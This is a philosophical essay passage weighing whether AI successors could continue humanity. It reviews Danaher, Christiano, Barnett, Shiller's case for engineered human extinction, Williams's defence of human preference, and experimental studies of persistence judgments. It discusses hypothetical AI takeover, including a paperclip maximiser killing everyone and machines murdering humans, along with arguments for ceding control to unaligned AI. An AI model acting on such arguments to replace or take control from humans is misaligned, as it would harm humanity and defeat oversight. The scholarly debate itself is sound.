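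### What Alexander wants a successor to keep

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* opens with an argument at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with either man, depending on what the digital life is like.

In his optimistic story, AI systems with recognisable hopes live peacefully beside humans, and some humans and AIs merge. They eventually settle the galaxy, where they remember us fondly, argue about politics and put up monuments to great robots. They also make art, though it would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In the pessimistic story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and destroys all human records because they contain atoms it can use.

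Besides consciousness and separate individuals, Alexander hopes a successor would keep art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would survive in almost any successor, since even an AI built only to make paperclips would need physics. Music might not, because it may be a by-product of how human brains work, and ruthlessly optimising an AI for one goal could eliminate it.

These are mostly capacities and activities, and they require no tie to us. A successor could dislike every piece of music we have written and still have music. Alexander doubts that merging with our machines will create such a tie. His example is chess, where for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

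Even if a successor kept everything on his list, Alexander feels some resistance, which he tests with another story. A fleet of aliens is coming to kill us and take the Earth. They are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks even Page would want humanity to win, and his explanation is that we have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

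The explanation is plausible, but the aliens in the story are both violent and foreign. If the fleet instead waited in orbit for ten thousand years, until the last human had died of natural causes, and then landed, the aliens would have violated nobody's rights. We might even be pleased that somebody would use the planet, but the aliens still wouldn't be a continuation of humanity.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

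In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that the right kind of machine could do for us what future humans do.

1. The lives that continue after we die are an important source of meaning in our own.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make such a "collective afterlife" more likely.
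4. Artificial offspring are more likely to secure it than biological offspring are.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The first premise comes from Samuel Scheffler's work on the collective afterlife, by which he means the survival of other people after one's own death. Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a long life but everyone else would die thirty days after you. Most of your projects would probably seem pointless. He then supposes instead that everyone is infertile, as in *The Children of Men*. He thinks people would still despair, even though nobody they loved would die early.

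Danaher infers from the infertility case that we care about future people because of general characteristics they share with us, and that they need not be our biological children. He finds it implausible that the shared characteristic is membership of our species. He thinks they matter to us because they live roughly as we do, with similar ways of thinking, similar values and a willingness to build on our knowledge and art. These characteristics belong to our phenotype, meaning the traits an organism has, as opposed to its genes.

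The infertility case doesn't support this as well as he thinks. It removes both human children and human-like lives, so the despair could be about losing either. To separate them, we would have to ask infertile people how they felt once they knew that machines would carry on. Knowing this would comfort some of them and leave others as miserable as before.

Danaher also asks you to imagine that the next generation is entirely artificial and resembles Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and that a catastrophe will wipe it out thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause as much despair as Scheffler's original case. It might, but people can also grieve over the destruction of a foreign city. The test shows that we could care about these beings once they existed, but not that they had taken the place of the humans who were never born.

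Danaher also has to defend the claim that machines could share our outlook. If our values depend on our bodies, beings with very different bodies might not have them. He replies that we could give machines similar bodies, and that the pursuit of knowledge, art and the relief of suffering has little to do with biology anyway. He would judge whether machines were conscious by their behaviour, as we do with our own children.

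Artificial offspring might be better at continuing our projects, because they wouldn't need air or water and could live long enough to reach other stars. But these differences conflict with the requirement that they resemble us. Danaher recognises this and wants their abilities to stay within the human range or only slightly beyond it, so that they keep caring about what we care about. Yet he also imagines them as tireless and perhaps free of pain. Beings who had never been ill or exhausted might preserve our hospitals and lullabies without understanding why they mattered to us.

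Danaher defines offspring as beings that humans make, but very little in his argument depends on our having made them. Strangers who found our libraries and took up our projects would meet most of his conditions. If he is right, the prospect of their arrival should comfort us nearly as much as the prospect of grandchildren.

### Insurance against extinction

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça want artificial successors only as a fallback. According to Alexandre Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, they regard human extinction as a tragedy, but propose preparing AI systems that could preserve much of what is valuable in human life if a pandemic or runaway climate change killed us all.

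Erler considers the objection that money for building successors would be better spent on preventing extinction, and accepts that planning for the worst is reasonable when prevention may fail. He is less convinced that the policy would help in a disaster caused by AI. A hostile superintelligence might stop the successors from being built, and a friendly AI strong enough to protect them from it could presumably protect us too.

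Erler's main worry is that the successors might feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that unconscious machines could be psychologically continuous with us, and Erler thinks this is coherent if memories and desires are defined by what they do. If psychological continuity is also what keeps a person in existence, we could survive our own extinction as "AI zombies".

But he doubts this would be worth much. Few people would want extra decades as a sleepwalker, even if they became superb at chess or finished a novel that no conscious being would ever read. He thinks the case for artificial successors is much stronger if they are conscious. If each of us could also survive as one of them, he would call the extinction "benign", because the individuals would outlive the species.

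If the machines would merely have our better qualities, the insurance Lavazza and Vilaça are offering is closer to life insurance than to fire insurance. Fire insurance can pay for a new house, but life insurance doesn't bring back the dead, and people buy it for the sake of someone else. Such machines might likewise do a great deal of good in the world without continuing humanity.

### Good successors without our values

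In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would still be a good successor. He counted an unaligned AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. This standard is demanding because, if extinction is worth nothing, the unaligned AI has to produce a future at least 90 per cent as good as an aligned one would.

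Christiano warned against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with one that would use its power well. We might owe a conscious machine decent treatment and still have good reason not to give it control. He thought people who trust AI successors picture them as children, when they could as easily picture a company. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a passage in which he imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

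Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, we would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. To avoid rewarding selfish civilizations, we would first check that they would do the same for others. He admitted that the plan was impractical. These beings would come from our computers, but we would have taught them nothing, so their lineage would connect them to us only very loosely. Christiano would trust them because they arose much as we did.

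He still preferred aligned AI, because it would leave us free to change our minds. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that unaligned successors flourishing on their own terms might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. He argues that a conscious machine might enjoy making paperclips as a person might enjoy owning an expensive watch, and that its enjoyment would count even if its goal seemed silly. He also expects AI systems trained largely on human data to pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, even if alignment fails. He doubts that humans who controlled their AI systems would fill the universe with happy beings, since most people spend their money on themselves and their families.

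Barnett uses "human species preservationism" to mean the view that the survival of the species matters beyond the lives of people who exist now. He illustrates it with a choice between delaying a cure for ageing by a century and accepting a one-percentage-point higher risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the added risk means 80 million expected deaths, while billions would die because of the delay. A preservationist could still accept the delay for the sake of the species. Barnett rejects the view partly because it discriminates by species.

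Someone can care about continuation without holding that view. Hanson, for example, hopes that AI systems will carry on our lineage, but he doesn't care about species membership. Whether we may favour our own successors is a question about partiality in general, and calling a preference speciesist doesn't answer it. Barnett's point about training data is more useful here because it suggests that AI systems would share some of our values as a result of their lineage. The outcome in the bottom left cell of the table may therefore be harder to reach than the paperclip stories suggest.

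### Holding one of them fixed

Lineage might matter only because it tends to produce shared values. We can test this by comparing two populations that are equally kind, curious and fond of music, one built by people and the other from a distant star. If lineage matters only for that reason, both should count equally as continuations of humanity.

There does seem to be a difference between successors descended from us and strangers who share our values, because many of our values have particular objects. People love Schubert's songs, want to save the Great Barrier Reef and hope that somebody will look after their parents' graves. The strangers may love songs and reefs, but they can't love these ones until they find them. Even if one of their composers had written exactly the same notes, they would be admiring her work and not Schubert's.

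Promises show the difference more clearly. If we bury nuclear waste and promise to guard it, our successors can keep that promise. Strangers could guard the site too, but only as a gift, because the promise wouldn't be theirs to keep.

So lineage matters even when general values are the same. But it need not begin with our giving birth to our successors or making them. If the strangers read our records, came to care about the graves and decided to honour our promises because we had made them, they would have started to inherit from us and would no longer fit the test case. It is doubtful whether they could continue a humanity that had been dead for ten thousand years, just as the scholars of Renaissance Florence did not become Athenians by learning a great deal from ancient Athens.

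Descendants who abandoned most of our particular values would probably still continue humanity, as we continue the ancient Greeks. If they also stopped listening to complaints and lived by a code that nobody could question, humanity would be much worse off, but many human societies have come close to living that way. If they lost the capacity to value anything, like the mining robots or our imagined descendants in the gut of a fish, it would be very hard to call them humanity. Among our descendants, then, whether a population continues humanity seems to depend on its capacities, while its particular values have more to do with how glad we should be about it.

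Suppose the AI systems in the takeover case are conscious and can love, grieve and feel ashamed. They have our lineage but not our particular values. Most people would still say that humanity had ended. Yet if a human movement with equally terrible goals had murdered everyone else on Earth, humanity would have survived in the murderers. Anyone who judges the two cases differently can't do so because of the killing or the terrible goals, since both cases involve them. The reason would have to be something else about the machines, such as their bodies, their birth or the way their minds work.

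## Experiments on how people judge persistence

Most people would probably say that humanity had ended if machines murdered everyone, but not if the murderers were human. Nobody appears to have asked them. Experimenters have asked thousands of people simpler questions about persistence, using stories about boats, patients and countries. The answers can show which cues people rely on, and whether these vary with culture or with the wording of the question. They can't show that a cue is a good reason, so ancestry could be a bad test of a nation's survival even if most people used it.

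### Two boats called Drifter

In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues turned Hobbes's version of the puzzle into a story about a rowboat. Over thirty years John replaces every plank of his boat, Drifter, and keeps the old planks in a shed. He then builds a second boat from them, following the original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, Suzy and Andy, who disagree about which of the two boats is Drifter. Participants had to side with one of the friends. The researchers collected answers from 2,722 people in 22 countries and dropped 296 who had misunderstood the story. Of the remaining 2,426, 64 per cent chose the repaired boat.

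Answers varied considerably between samples. In Italy 82 per cent chose the repaired boat, and in Mongolia people split evenly. In Colombia, where the participants belonged to the indigenous Nasa people, 71 per cent chose the boat made of old planks. So did 63 per cent of a Bedouin sample, though that could be chance because the sample had only 38 people. Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies may give more weight to material, and people in industrial societies more weight to form. They cite earlier research in which Yucatec Maya speakers classified objects by material and English speakers by shape. Two small samples are weak evidence, but the idea is worth testing further.

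People on both sides were confident, rating their certainty at about 79 out of 100 on average. More reflective people were more evenly divided. Of those who scored highest on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, 58 per cent chose the repaired boat, compared with 76 per cent of those who scored lowest.

Rose and colleagues conclude that our concept of persistence contains two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, which people weigh differently. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) objects that the results don't show whether the case is a genuine puzzle. Disagreement between people doesn't mean that any one of them feels torn, and the original study didn't let participants answer "both".

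Five later experiments, each with roughly a hundred or somewhat more British or American participants, did offer that choice. "Both" was the most common answer every time, chosen by 44 to 71 per cent. When participants then had to pick one boat, their answers depended on the story. When the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66 per cent picked the repaired boat, but only half did when the friends wanted it for a maritime museum exhibition. In a shorter story about a ship, with no friends and no outing, 68 per cent picked the one built from old parts.

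Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher, argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups, even in studies that find statistically significant differences. The Drifter results partly fit this, since in most places a majority favored the repaired boat. But the majorities were often small, and changing the story could reverse them. Judgments about successors might be just as sensitive. People could judge the same AI population differently depending on whether they are thinking about who will run the hospitals or who will inherit the museums.

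### Is he still Jim?

In most experiments on personal identity, participants judge whether someone whose mind has changed is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one version of what happened next, then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, and little different, at 2.7, when he had lost the ability to recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost his memories of his own life, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

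In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent and memories 39 per cent, but ratings varied widely between memories. Losing traumatic memories scored 66 per cent and losing cherished memories of time with parents 53 per cent, while forgetting how to ride a bike scored only 20 per cent. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent, more than most of the moral traits, while losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19 per cent.

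These differences suggest that people care about whatever sustains a person's relationships. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found more direct evidence. Their participants thought that changes to memories, or to widely shared moral beliefs such as those about murder, would alter a person more than changes to preferences or to controversial moral beliefs such as those about abortion. The more they expected a change to affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change who they were. If people judge populations in the same way, they may ask whether they could live with a successor before they ask what it remembers. That would help explain why a hostile AI population seems less like us than a friendly one trained on the same record, but nobody has tested whether people judge populations this way.

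It is also unclear what people mean when they deny that the patient is still Jim. We might say that a friend who comes back transformed from a semester abroad isn't the same person, without meaning that she has ceased to exist. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated part of the transplant experiment with 183 people and also asked how many people the story describes, apart from the doctors. They left out 12 participants who counted three or more. The table compares the results.

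| What the patient lacks afterwards | "Still Jim", original study | "Still Jim", repeat | Counted one person, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| Memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

*Higher "still Jim" scores mean stronger disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 7.*

Loss of conscience again produced the most disagreement, although this time the difference between conscience and memory could have been due to chance. But nearly all participants counted one person, whatever the patient had lost, and they overwhelmingly agreed that the man who woke up was born in Chicago, where Jim had grown up. They therefore seem to have thought that one man had lived through a terrible change.

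Schwenkler and colleagues found the same pattern in a story about Phineas, a railroad worker whose character changes after an iron spike goes through his head. Participants were more likely to call him a different person if he had become cruel than if he had become kind, but in both versions more than nine in ten counted only one man in the story. By contrast, most participants in other experiments judged that replacing someone's entire brain with another person's resulted in a different individual, though a substantial minority disagreed.

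Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* offers an explanation of such cases. Some concepts have both a descriptive use and a use that carries an ideal. A woman who works in a laboratory but makes up her data is a scientist in the first sense but not in the second. The man after the accident may likewise be Phineas in only one sense.

"Humanity" probably works the same way, since we call cruelty inhuman even though humans are often cruel. Someone who says that an AI population "wouldn't be humanity" could mean that humanity had ended, or only that it had betrayed its ideals. A survey could try to separate these meanings with a question like the one about Chicago, asking whether the population living in 3026 is the one that built the pyramids.

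### Countries that change for the better

The experiments closest to the question of humanity's persistence concern groups and institutions. For *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues invented a small country called Bellshore. In one version, most of its regions teach people to express their opinions freely, and later most teach them to discriminate against anyone different. The other version reverses the order. Other participants read about a rock band, a university, a conference or a physics paper that got better or worse.

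The team recruited 320 people online and kept 234 after comprehension checks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the thing was no longer the same. The average rating was 5.67 when it had deteriorated and 4.99 when it had improved. The difference is real, but both averages lie above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned towards saying that even the improved things were not the same. The story had ten versions, so only about 23 people read each one. The results for the country were in the same direction as the rest, but the researchers did not test them separately.

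What counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. In a second experiment, with 244 people, a scout club and a conference became either more conservative or more liberal. Participants were more inclined to say that the group had lost its identity when it moved away from their own politics, though the correlations were modest, at about 0.25. Still, two people could agree on every fact about an AI population and disagree about whether it was still "us" because one liked its values and the other did not.

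De Freitas and colleagues think that people assume by default that a thing is good at its core. To test this, they told 640 people about a school in Nazi Germany that taught ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. If the story said that the academic subjects were the school's essence, participants were more inclined to say that the school no longer existed when it dropped those subjects than when it dropped the ideology. If the story said that the ideology was the essence, the pattern reversed, with averages of 5.46 when the school dropped the ideology and 4.04 when it dropped the academic subjects. Participants can't have been using "not the same school" merely to express disapproval, since in this case they were more inclined to say it when the school improved. By the same logic, someone who thought humanity was cruel at its core might deny that a population of gentle machines continued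 it.

Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, argue that purpose is the important cue, and that goodness matters because people assume things have good purposes. They used the same school but added versions in which it stopped teaching and became either an organisation that helped Jews or a weapons laboratory. On a scale where 7 means that the old school still exists, the 293 participants averaged 4.24 if it went on teaching and 2.75 if it stopped. The moral change made a smaller difference, with averages of 3.83 if the school became better and 3.15 if it became worse. Across their experiments, which also covered a band, a physics paper and a gardening tool, the effect of goodness disappeared once they controlled for purpose.

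The experiments did not test a nation, and it isn't obvious what purpose a nation has. People who think humanity has a purpose would find it easier to judge whether a successor keeps that purpose. Someone who agrees with Faggella that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness might see a conscious machine population as the same torch in a new material, because it would do the same job. Someone who thinks humanity has no purpose would not have this reason to see the machines as a continuation.

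One of the earlier experiments that Rose and colleagues describe shows that a cue can reliably affect people's judgments without being a good reason for them. Participants read about a rock whose function was to provide minerals for certain micro-organisms. Their judgments of whether the rock still existed depended on whether it still provided the minerals, with no detectable difference between a rock that had been dented and one that had been ground to powder. Two of the three philosophers conclude that such judgments rest on superstition and that metaphysicians should ignore them, but the third disagrees. Even someone who trusts ordinary judgment about most things might hesitate to say that a rock still exists after it has been ground to powder.

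### Real groups and the end of humanity

Psychologists have also asked people about groups they actually belong to. In *Perceived collective continuity*, Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007) developed a questionnaire that measures two beliefs. The first, which they call cultural continuity, is that the group has kept its values and customs and handed them down. The second, historical continuity, is that each period of the group's past led to the next. A person can hold one belief without the other. For example, a Frenchwoman might think her compatriots have abandoned nearly everything their ancestors believed, and still see the Revolution, the empires and the republics as parts of one connected history.

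The distinction is useful for thinking about successors because an AI population might keep our customs through a violent break, or change them all in steps that each grew out of the last. But the questionnaire measures how continuous people feel their group to be, and even a strong feeling of continuity can be mistaken. It has no questions about what would end the group.

The best-known research on attitudes to extinction is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, with 2,507 British and American participants in all. It builds on Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction destroys the whole human future. The experimenters replaced the first war with a catastrophe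 that kills 80 per cent of people and asked which difference was greater. Participants thought extinction was bad and that we should prevent it, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit.

More participants agreed when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them, or when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences. When survival would lead to a much better world, about three quarters agreed. The researchers infer that people ordinarily focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. If so, many people may object to the takeover case mainly because of the killing, and a peaceful succession might trouble them less even if they thought it ended humanity just as completely. The experiments can't settle this because their extinction scenarios included no successors.

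No published experiment or survey appears to measure directly whether people would see an AI population as humanity's descendants or its replacement. Opposition to developing powerful AI doesn't settle the question, since someone could regard a successor as a rightful heir and still not want humanity to die out for its sake. Sympathy for digital minds doesn't settle it either, because people can want to protect whales without thinking of them as humanity's heirs.

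A good study would need to vary the successors' origin, values and manner of arrival separately. For instance, some participants could read about peaceful AI systems trained on human writing and others about equally peaceful visitors from another star. Participants would also need to answer separate questions about whether humanity had survived, whether they cared about the successors as their own, and whether the outcome was good. The wording would matter a great deal, because calling the machines "children", as Moravec did, would suggest that humanity had survived, while calling them "replacements" would suggest that it had not.

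## Are the criteria principled or only familiar?

The criteria for judging whether a successor population continues humanity may guide our judgments without being good reasons for them. Descent, culture, likeness of mind and overlap have nearly always occurred together in human history, so we have rarely had to learn which of them we care about.

The criteria for motherhood also used to coincide. Until the late twentieth century, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. In vitro fertilisation separated the two roles, and lawmakers and courts had to choose between them. English law treats the woman who carries the baby as its mother. In a surrogacy dispute in 1993, the Supreme Court of California decided for the genetic mother because she had intended to bring the child up. The old idea of a mother didn't settle which role should count, so each side had to give reasons.

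A continuity criterion is principled if its defenders can give a reason for it that still holds when the other familiar features are missing, and if they treat like cases alike. For example, if growing up in a culture makes an immigrant's daughter a member of it, anyone who excludes a machine that takes part just as fully has to name a relevant difference. The criterion must also pick out something worth caring about. A rule that humanity continues only in beings with ten fingers could be applied consistently, but nobody has a reason to care how many fingers a successor has.

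### The case against every criterion

Nick Bostrom doubts that the biological concept of a species identifies what we have reason to value, and the same doubt applies to the other criteria. Biologists use the concept to describe how living things divide into groups, and it would be a coincidence if it also marked the limits of what we should care about. Philosophers likewise developed psychological connectedness to explain the survival of persons, not of populations. Bostrom's doubt doesn't refute any criterion, but anyone who defends one has to argue for its connection with value.

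Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* goes much further and argues that we should want something better to replace us. His argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that we will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. The second is that we will find it fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, desires we can't satisfy, and bodies that decay.

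1. We should make later generations much better off when doing so would cost us comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
2. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans do, and use resources more efficiently.
3. Humanity could give way to them at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
4. So once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

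Shiller calls the first premise the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He derives the principle from a less controversial one, that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off to gain a little for ourselves. Most people accept this about global warming, even though our energy choices also affect which people are born. If different people will exist depending on what we do, we can't be lowering any particular person's well-being. So our reason must be that we shouldn't choose the worse of two futures, and Shiller thinks this gives us an equal reason to choose the better one. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

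His thesis is gentler than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being much smaller than the one before, with artificial progeny to keep the last humans company. He would let people go on having children. He claims only that this would be the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, not that we have a duty to do it.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make our lives better. He replies that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, even gambling problems. Nobody teaches their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency later. The second is that we should improve human beings instead. He answers that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and land. The third is that humans add to the diversity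 of the world. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could be more diverse than we are, but he would accept keeping a few small human communities, in which case humanity would not go extinct.

The argument doesn't require the creatures to be our creations. If we learned that an alien species would live better on Earth than humans or anything we could build, then by the same reasoning we should dwindle and leave the planet to them. The reasoning applies to families too. Suppose a clinic offers a couple a choice between their own embryo and a stranger's embryo with better prospects. On Shiller's principle, the good and decent thing would presumably be to choose the stranger's, which is hard to believe.

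Shiller's argument depends heavily on what counts as a loss to ourselves. He counts the loneliness that the last humans might feel but not the end of humanity itself, because he attributes our attachment to our own existence to the kind of bias that also favours one's own sex or race. People who think the attachment is justified will therefore reject his third premise. He needs an independent argument that the attachment is a bias, but he offers only the comparison with racism.

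### The human point of view

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three families. Pro-extinctionists such as Shiller think the right kind of extinction would be an improvement. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad, so a peaceful and voluntary extinction would not be bad. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity would be a loss beyond any harm done in bringing it about. Anyone who defends a further-loss view against Shiller has to say what would be lost even if happier beings took our place.

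Bernard Williams defended our preference for human beings in *The Human Prejudice*, which can be set out in premises.

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant.
2. So things can be important only from some particular point of view, and the one from which we ask these questions is human.
3. From that point of view, human beings matter more to us than other creatures do.
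4. So we can favour human beings without claiming that they are more important in the scheme of things.

Critics say that "it's a human being" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists seldom gave "he's white" as their whole reason. When challenged, they added claims, such as that black people were less intelligent, and those claims were false and served to protect the system. By contrast, people who hear that human beings are in a burning building send help without needing any theory of human superiority. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the preference for humans innocent, since a critic could say it shows how deep the prejudice goes.

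Williams ends with a fantasy about visitors from space, whom the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* call "superior but disgusting". If the visitors concluded, fairly and on good evidence, that the world would go better without us, some humans might feel obliged to agree. Williams thought the only question left to ask those humans would be "Which side are you on?", as Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes it. He warned that people who hope to justify everything about humanity to a higher authority will end in self-deception or in hatred of humanity. Shiller's closing wish that we should have "the grace to step out of the way" comes close to the attitude Williams warned about, although people can want their successors to be happier than they are without hating humanity.

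Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several criticisms by the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. A more serious one is that Williams underestimates how similar preferring one's species is to preferring one's race. People have demanded to know which side someone is on in race riots and religious wars, and sometimes the decent thing was to side with the other group.

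Williams's argument also does not specify who "we" are. Someone like Moravec could accept all four of its premises and still feel kinship with machines. This matters for Finneron-Burns, who relies on Williams to define humanity.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general reason for resisting replacement. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some people apply this reasoning to humanity.

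1. If something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it, and not only to keep up the total amount of value.
2. If we would exchange it for anything slightly better, we are treating it as a mere container for value.
3. Humanity exists and is valuable.
4. So we have a reason to keep humanity even if something better could take its place.

Suppose a museum could melt down ten fine bronze statues and cast eleven equally fine new ones from the metal. A curator who agreed to this would have misunderstood her job. Shiller's proposal looks similar, since it would replace existing humanity with creatures that don't exist yet.

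But statues stay the same, while humanity replaces nearly all its members every century, so conserving humanity must mean keeping something that continues as people die and others are born. To apply Cohen's argument, we would first have to say what that something is, and the criteria disagree about this. If a population of AI systems would continue humanity, a succession conserves what Cohen wants to conserve; otherwise, his argument is a reason to avoid it. The argument therefore gives us a reason to care whether the population would continue humanity, but we can't use it to decide whether it would.

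Samuel Scheffler argues that our own attachments give us reasons to want humanity to go on. People value things such as a language, a trade or a friendship, and to value something is partly to want it to last. Most of these things can last only if there are later generations. People are also attached to humanity itself, which Scheffler understands as a form of life with a culture and a history. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* presents his claim that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters to us more than our own. He starts from how people would probably react if they knew that everyone else would die thirty days after their own deaths.

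Reasons based on attachment still apply when a successor has only some of the familiar features, because we can ask what people are attached to and whether the successor would preserve it. Danaher relied on this when he proposed artificial offspring. But these reasons change as attachments change. If children grew up closer to AI companions than to other people, Scheffler's argument would give them more reason to care about the companions' future than about humanity's. Someone attached to the purity of her race would also seem to have reasons of this kind, unless we can show that her attachment is mistaken, which requires knowing what is worth being attached to.

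The philosopher Toby Handfield expects attachment to eventually conflict with impartial morality. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he is fairly confident that these will eventually favour hastening our extinction, leaving our descendants with a difficult and perhaps tragic choice.

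### Humanity for its own sake

Frick argues that humanity, like natural wonders, works of art and cultures, has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. Sustaining something needn't involve making more of it. Someone who values friendship, for example, will look after her friends but need not make as many as possible. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives, whether or not we have any reason to increase the number of happy people. He adds that this reason can disappear or be outweighed if future lives would not be worth living.

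Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, attacks this last qualification. He argues that anyone who adds a value of humanity to the welfare of future people will struggle to say how much that value weighs. To simplify his example, suppose humanity's future would consist of a thousand lives. Survival is presumably better than extinction if all of them would be barely worth living, but he expects even Frick to prefer extinction if all of them would be barely not worth living. We can get from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time from barely good to barely bad.

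If only welfare counts, survival stops being better than extinction at exactly 500 good lives and 500 bad ones. On Frick's view, survival should still be better at that point, because humanity also has final value of its own. If extinction is preferable at 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, humanity's final value is so small that a single mildly bad life cancels it. If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some lower number of good lives, perhaps 400, and Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 400 over 399.

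A defender might say that the futures in the middle are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly equal to it. People say something similar about whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, since one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't settle it. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, but replies that the futures must still become clearly worse than extinction at some point, and this point looks just as arbitrary.

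Fanciullo has found a real gap in these views, but other views have it too. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes off the average commute would justify knocking down Chartres Cathedral, but that doesn't mean the cathedral is worth no more than its visitors' enjoyment. Adding up welfare looks precise only because Fanciullo has already divided the lives into barely good and barely bad. In practice we would have to decide how much pain outweighs a given amount of joy, and we have no principled figure for that either. Fanciullo himself claims only to have shown that such values are suspect, not that they don't exist. He also sets aside Scheffler's reasons of attachment.

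Fanciullo considers an extinction that leaves no successors, so he doesn't discuss replacement. But if extinction is bad only because future welfare is lost, then nothing is lost when successors with equally good lives replace us, and something is gained if their lives are better. A reader who accepts Fanciullo's argument has few grounds left for rejecting Shiller's thesis.

### Whose business is unfinished?

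Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, locates the loss in what humanity has started and not completed. He distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and reaching it would be a great achievement. Art probably has no such goal, so we can continue it but not complete it. Knutzen faults Scheffler's account for making continuation central, because each generation could then be content with a culture that never changed.

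Knutzen argues that humanity has begun some long projects with worthwhile goals, that reaching these goals or getting closer to them would be valuable, and that extinction soon would prevent this. He concludes that we have a reason to want humanity to continue. He stresses that finishing something has no value unless the goal does, and that this value is separate from welfare. He would find it meaningful to learn how common intelligent life is in the universe even if it made nobody happier. One could object that a pattern of achievements that benefits nobody is as pointless as a chain of lights that nobody sees. Knutzen answers that science differs from the lights because people have reasons to care about understanding nature.

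He accepts that his account is only part of the truth. The account would give no reason to regret extinction once humanity had completed all its projects, but few people think we would then be free to die out.

Knutzen compares the work of generations to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which early runners share in a victory they never see. The comparison is a good way to test successors. A team can win with a new runner it has trained and handed the baton, but not with a spectator who grabs the baton, however fast he runs. Knutzen imagines human beings carrying the baton and doesn't discuss whether a machine could join the team. But his reasoning depends on whether the runners took the project over from us and continued it as the same project, not on their ancestry. If we were replaced by beings from another star who had completed their own physics long ago, they would know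 everything we hoped to find out, but they would not be continuing our science.

### Testing the criteria

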